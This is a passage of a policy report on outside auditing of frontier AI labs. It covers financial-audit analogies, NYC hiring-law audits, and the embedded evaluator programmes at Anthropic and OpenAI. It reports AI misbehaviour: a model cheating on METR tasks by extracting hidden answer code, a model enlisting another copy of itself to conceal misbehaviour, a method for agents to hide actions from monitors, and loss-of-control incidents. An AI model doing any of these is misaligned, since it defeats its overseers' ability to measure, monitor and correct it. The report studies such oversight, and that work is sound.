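| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
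|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

This looks like a large improvement since 2023, though much of it only reversed an earlier decline. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on whether audits improved so much in one year. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17 per cent. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but the commentary found nothing similar this time.

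In the meantime, the PCAOB had come under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration, and in about a year its leadership was replaced and its budget cut, according to *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026). The number of enforcement actions it completed fell to 37 in 2025, the first annual drop since 2020, and 31 of those came before its chair left, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

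Either better audits or gentler inspections would lower the deficiency rate. Inspectors still found many faults elsewhere, which is some evidence against a general softening of inspections. Flook reports rates of 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms. The rate for audits of brokerages was 66 per cent, down from more than 75 per cent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

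These figures also cannot show whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved audits, because the PCAOB did not exist before 2002 and nobody has comparable results from before then. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for the audit profession, warns that inspections are not a full assessment of a firm. That caution applies to good results as much as bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB for frontier AI developers, and a government that disliked its findings could weaken it in the same way.

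### New York's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring software failed for reasons that had little to do with payment. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. If it advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. Under American employment rules, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law does not require any particular score.

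For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search online for these audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample was largely employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so we can learn little from it about warehouses or restaurants.

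The evidence does not show that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its own hiring process, and outsiders have no way to check those descriptions.

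An employer's audit may be missing from public view because the employer does not use such software, has never heard of the law, or has decided that the law does not apply to it. The employer may also still be looking for an auditor, have put the report where nobody can find it, or have kept a bad result private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

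The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result could save a client money. Wright and colleagues calculated that fines under the city's law could reach at most $547,500 a year, whereas a bad ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

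More audits have since appeared, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

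Even an honest auditor paid by someone else could not have solved this problem, because the employer decided whether it needed an audit and, in practice, whether anyone saw the result. An AI developer would have the same freedom if it could decide which of its internal models were important enough to audit.

### Who else could pay?

Philanthropists and the developers themselves now provide most of the money for outside assessment of AI. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors competing for developers' contracts will end up "rubber stamping" the developers' claims. They list several other funding sources in an appendix but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Each would remove only some of the pressure on auditors.

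A pooled fund would be closest to the Gujarat experiment. Every frontier developer would pay a levy, and a regulator or independent body would use the money to pay auditors. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since an audit's estimated price is tiny beside the leading developers' revenues. The difficulty is who controls the fund. If an industry association runs it, the companies under audit are collectively still the auditor's client. Because there are so few frontier developers, one could also provide much of the money and threaten to leave a voluntary scheme. A compulsory levy, like the fees that finance the PCAOB, would prevent that but would require legislation.

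A pool does little good if the company can still choose its auditor, so an outside body would also have to assign one. Assignment was simple in Gujarat because the audit firms did similar work and each visit took about a day. AI evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so random assignment might give a sabotage investigation to an evaluator that specialises in biology. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where starting with a new client is expensive, but a longer assignment gives the auditor and the client more time to grow close. The company might also object that its assigned auditor was a security risk, and the assigning body would have trouble telling a real concern from an excuse.

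Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy, and the harm from a dangerous model might go far beyond it. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no financial reason to pay someone to investigate those risks. Even for the risks they do cover, insurers have few past claims to help them estimate the cost of rare disasters.

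Large customers could pay instead, especially in regulated industries such as banking and health care. But all would benefit from the same audit, so each would prefer that another customer paid. A hospital also has good reason to ask about the product it buys, but much less reason to pay for an audit of a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

If the government paid auditors, they would be free from commercial pressure but exposed to political pressure. A new administration can cut the budget, as happened to the PCAOB. If the US government had paid for an audit of Anthropic during its dispute with the company over military uses of Claude, many people would have distrusted the result whatever it was.

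None of these arrangements solves the problem of access. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may feel pressure to soften a finding to get access to the next model, and this applies even to evaluators that take no fee, such as METR. An auditor that takes a fee from the company but has guaranteed access might well be more independent than an unpaid one whose access is not guaranteed.

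### From chimneys to frontier models

The auditors in Gujarat measured quantities that other people could measure again, and compared them with limits fixed in law. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same checkpoint, or read a sample of the same logs, and find out whether the first team had skipped work or left out bad results. But if the tests are poor, both teams could agree on a wrong answer, however they are paid.

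AI evaluators may not yet have the problem that the Gujarat reform was meant to solve. Duflo and colleagues found auditors inventing data on a large scale, but there is no comparable evidence about the organisations that test frontier models, whose published complaints are mostly about access and time. The conflict over payment will probably become more serious if audits become compulsory and commercial firms compete for the work on price, as they did in Gujarat. A central pool would be easier to set up before those firms have clients to lose.

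In accounting, only four very large audit firms remained after Andersen's collapse, so a regulator that wanted to ban one would have to consider who would take over its clients. AI auditing has even fewer organisations with the necessary skills. An oversight body might hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of the two or three that could examine a particular danger, and those organisations would be aware of that reluctance.

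Honest reports also achieved more in Gujarat when plants expected a penalty. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. If no regulator, customer or insurer is prepared to act on an audit that finds problems, a developer may accept the criticism and carry on as before.

Back-checks are probably the easiest part of the experiment to copy, because they do not require a new way of paying auditors. Tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate even at plants that still hired and paid them. A developer and its evaluators could agree now to have another organisation recheck a random fifth of the evaluators' findings, with no advance notice of which ones.

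## How close do the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI come to an audit?

Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in late 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's team at Anthropic can use most of what the company's own risk assessors use, and may publish its conclusions without permission. OpenAI's four assessors each study a narrower question and depend more on the company for what they can see and publish. METR's work could become close to an audit, although Anthropic chose its own examiner and no outside standard defines a satisfactory result. Neither programme appears to have published a report by early December 2026, so this comparison relies mostly on the announced terms.

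### Testing under a confidentiality agreement

Before these agreements, evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model from outside the company. METR worked this way in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The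 71-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but OpenAI supplied some of the most important evidence itself. An auditor would want to repeat a sample of OpenAI's tests before relying on the scores.

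OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, though only access to OpenAI's internal systems could show whether later models were learning to hide it.

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tried that kind of access between 21 July and 11 August. They looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, using internal code, internal documents and conversations with some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI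 received a 61-page report. It could remove sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose any removals. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, in an essay described in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The first step in his plan was to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI later dismissed, describe his promise as "ongoing, employee-like access". Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord, which commits them to some form of outside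 assessment.

"Employee-like" can mean many things. An ordinary employee can usually question colleagues on other teams without approval and follow discussions in the company's messaging channels. But she cannot publish what she learns, whereas an evaluator has to be able to. A company may therefore hesitate to tell an evaluator secrets it might tell an employee.

The negotiations stalled over control of publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts Reuters' finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings said that the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Another source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become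 more open in the talks. In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk-assessment teams, under terms set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

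The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally intends to share architecture details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Anthropic says it is cautious because the same evaluators may work for other companies, which creates a risk of leaks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

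That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for the team to check its work with colleagues, as secrecy rules do for advisers. The team has only six people, so some subjects will probably have only one specialist.

Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions within narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was redacted. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions.

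Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that no law requires Anthropic to renew.

METR, at least, does not need Anthropic's money. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It could publish something Anthropic disliked without running short of money, but it would risk losing access to the next model.

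### Three tiers, and SecureBio's review

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights and much wider access.

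SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. After this review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic has good reason to be careful, because a detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard could help a terrorist. But requiring approval for the whole review restricts more than those details, and readers cannot tell whether a criticism went unpublished because it was dangerous or only because it was embarrassing.

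The low tier may also conflict with the freedom to publish that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises external reviewers of risk reports. It is unclear whether SecureBio's work counts as such a review. If it does, Anthropic has given SecureBio less freedom than the policy promises. Otherwise, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons may not have had a reviewer with that freedom.

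METR has shown that a reviewer of these reports can be blunt. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research.

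METR's two reviews of the August report, on misalignment and automated research, came out on 20 October and 5 November. Both appeared at least seven weeks after the report, too late to influence Anthropic's decisions on it.

Anthropic's other named evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Its planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware reports that the two have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. This joint commitment gives Faculty a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. Arthur Andersen had a similar reason to avoid upsetting Enron, because it sold Enron other services alongside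 the audit. Accenture could also end up assessing safeguards it helped build.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR also completed a separate study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that the study had begun well before the embedded programme and was not part of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study is still the best available evidence of what evaluators can achieve with deep access to Anthropic and how redactions affect the result.

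From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty.

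Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR got access to newer, unreleased models and included them, its estimate from the same kind of benchmark data rose to 1.9. In interviews and polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

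METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Auditors make this kind of check, and nobody outside Anthropic could have made it without access to the internal material.

Readers had much less chance to check METR's work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. METR acknowledged that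 the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. His argument is serious, and financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential, but a public inspector can review their files. As far as is known, no third party can do that for METR's work at Anthropic. A second vetted evaluator could repeat a sample of the analysis on Anthropic's premises, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, without publishing anything sensitive.

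The embedded team should face fewer redactions because they are limited to agreed categories. UA.News reports that these include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, but does not make clear whether the list is complete. If training details can also be redacted, the team's first report could lose the same kind of evidence.

The November study also raised the question of what a company must do about a finding. METR can argue in public that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but Anthropic decides whether it agrees. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against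 the policy.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, were already established evaluators. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit research lab that develops ways to examine AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table gives the terms as quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

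| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | The public, in two reports |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its monitors missed? | Unclear | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's attempts at tasks, plus monitoring records for that run | Unclear |
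| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, some researchers | The public, except for results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal during training? | Unclear | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

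OpenAI usually offers to pay its assessors, but it is unclear whether it is paying those other than METR. Goodfire's work looks most like ordinary contract research, because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that recently discussed a sale to OpenAI would struggle to meet most auditors' standards of independence, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values being separate.

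Apollo's assignment most resembles part of an audit because Apollo starts from claims and looks for evidence against them. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether demanding tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use will be especially hard to confirm. OpenAI promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged for the first stage of Apollo's work. The flagged cases would not include attempts that the monitors missed, and the researchers who tested the system in the summer found a way to hide hundreds of actions from it. Apollo will need broad samples of unflagged activity to say much about this claim, and it may be able to get them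 in the second stage.

METR can choose its own priorities and change its methods, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts, so a very large run is a sensible place to look for cheating and concealment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. California sued OpenAI in the same week and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A study of one training run will not establish whether OpenAI handled those incidents well.

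OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the monitors, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

### Talking to staff and publishing what they say

Each assessment begins with an agreement on its scope and the access, resources and safety arrangements it needs. OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access to particular information to protect intellectual property or for security or technical reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

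Apollo may speak freely with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers finding out.

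Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish something an employee said in these conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher mentions that someone switched off a monitor for two days. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it does not have those records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers what the researcher said.

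A good reason for such a rule is that an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour. An auditor would also want records to support an oral account, but would not normally need the client's consent to rely on an interview. OpenAI's rule is most restrictive when staff and managers give different accounts, which is when interviews are most useful.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. As at Anthropic, the assessor's main recourse in a dispute is to complain publicly. Neither company appears to have named an outsider who could decide whether a redaction was justified.

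### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the programme. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The dismissals therefore directly affected the programme, because employees have to decide how openly to talk to the new assessors.

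The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information. In their letter, the three wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed. Wang described a different incident. She wrote that she had accidentally opened one of an executive's emails, which she could see because the IT department had failed to withdraw her access, and had reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to The Information for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. No independent finding has settled the dispute.

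The researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from Altman's pledge, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November protocols partly meet the second request, because employees can now find out whether they are on the approved list. But the researchers wanted staff to be able to consult outside experts closely and without fear, and a list is more likely to make unapproved employees stay silent.

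After the announcement, all three criticised the programme as a retreat from employee-like access and warned that its structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. All three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, so their criticism calls for some caution, but the published terms support much of it.

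### The companies' defence

Critics with no such dispute made similar points. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called the scope of METR's work extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

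OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. That fairly describes Apollo's work. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. A pilot may well need to start small, but Altman had not described his pledge as a pilot. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

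The companies' worries about leaks are also reasonable. Evaluators may work for several developers and could accidentally carry a secret from one to another. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI could keep its data on its own computers, as it did in the summer exercise. That would protect its secrets without limiting whom an assessor may talk to.

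Anthropic's programme is also good evidence that a leading developer can give evaluators wider access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and has similar secrets, yet it encourages its staff to talk to METR. OpenAI's caution will look wiser if this leads to a serious leak, but otherwise it will become harder to argue that companies must limit access to protect their secrets.

### How the two programmes compare with an audit

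The table compares the programmes on the five questions that distinguish evaluators from auditors and other bodies.

| Question | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| What may the evaluators see? | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see, apart from the excluded categories | What each agreed assessment requires, without internal Slack |
| Who chooses the subject? | METR may report on risks, incidents and practices; its exact freedom to choose is unclear | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement |
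| Can they publish? | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | It varies; Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but may have to leave out the evidence |
| Must anyone act on the findings? | No known duty | No known duty |
| Who appoints and pays them? | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fee | OpenAI chose all four; METR takes no fee and the others' terms are unclear |

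The audit Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the whole company. METR could attempt this at Anthropic, because it may report on the company's practices as well as its models. At OpenAI, four organisations examine separate parts of the problem, and no lead auditor is responsible for combining their evidence. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main function. All four could find that the systems they examined work well even if managers had ignored a required safety check elsewhere.

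Auditors also need to know that nothing important is missing from what they are shown. METR's team at Anthropic can look around the company's systems and may find a model or an incident that nobody mentioned. METR's team at OpenAI will study a run that the company has identified. It could find serious problems in that run, but it wouldn't necessarily learn about any other run.

Neither company has announced an outside standard for the evaluators to apply, so METR can judge Anthropic's conduct mainly against the company's own policy. No regulator inspects the evaluators' work the way accounting regulators inspect the work of auditors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's reviewers of risk reports. If that power does not already cover the embedded evaluators, extending it to them would take part of the choice of evaluators away from management.

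Judged by access alone, METR's work at Anthropic could qualify for the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, which requires months of work, samples of logs and interviews across several teams. It probably doesn't qualify for the third, which requires full access to every model's design, because METR's access excluded model architecture. Nobody can assign a level with confidence until METR describes what it checked for itself and what it accepted from Anthropic. Apollo may reach a similar depth on its one question, covert behaviour, but a sound answer to that question would not be an audit of OpenAI.

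OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results influence decisions to release models, which none of the first four assessments covers. If Transluce can publish what it learns, including any case where managers released a model despite poor results, this assessment could bring OpenAI closer to an audit than a longer study of another training run would.

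## Which laws and pledges require outside assessment?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The European Union's code of practice already requires its signatories to have outsiders test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will use an external auditor or evaluator, but no law requires them to keep that promise. California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, and a developer could probably comply by disclosing that it used none.

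| Instrument | Who must comply | Outside assessment required | Who sees the result | Start date | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An auditor or evaluator checks whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | Signed September 2026; auditor due by 31 December | No penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent third party audits compliance every year | The law has rules on reporting and publication | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Civil penalties |
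| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | The public sees the developer's own account | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessors, and developers that volunteer | None | Depends on the assessment | SB 813 from January 2027; state certifies assessors by January 2028 | Nothing for a developer that stays out |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | The public sees the developer's own account | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
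| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | None; the provider may run the tests itself | The EU's AI Office | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | The AI Office | As for the Act | The company must show in some other way that it obeys the Act |

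### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight to which the companies agreed:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into computer systems;
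- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough that a four-month study of one monitoring system might count, and so might a review of the whole company. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Its fourth commitment improves on an advisory panel, because the outsiders report to directors, who have the legal power to overrule management. But none of the four commitments requires a company to publish what the outsiders find.

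The Accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open turning its measures into law later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Accord had no penalties or timetable when it was signed, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

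When officials met the six companies again on 3 December, the companies promised to have both the internal team and the outside auditor in place by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Some of the companies may argue that they have already hired their auditor. OpenAI wrote in November that the work of its four outside assessors supported its commitments under the Accord, ITPro reported, although none of the four is auditing the company as a whole.

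A company that broke the Accord might still get into legal trouble if it lied about the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim to have an independent auditor could count as deception. But a company that missed the deadline and said so would not have deceived anyone.

### Is there a standards body?

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI, does not appear to have created a standards body by early December. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator, leads it with three other officials. It had no statutory authority or budget when it began. According to MeriTalk, Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including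 whether it would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models.

The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael of the Defense Department is building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The Force must also give Trump a report on AI risks. The report is to cover standards for advanced models, among other subjects, according to press accounts of the charter relayed by UA.News in *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*.

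The industry could create a standards body instead. On 15 September, two weeks before the Accord, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They were modelling it on the private organisation that regulates American brokers. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may allow the companies to set up such a body. The Accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. CNA's account of the December meeting does not mention a new body.

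The brokers' organisation has power because federal law makes most brokers join it and a government agency supervises it. An AI developer could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as it disliked a ruling. Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

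### Illinois

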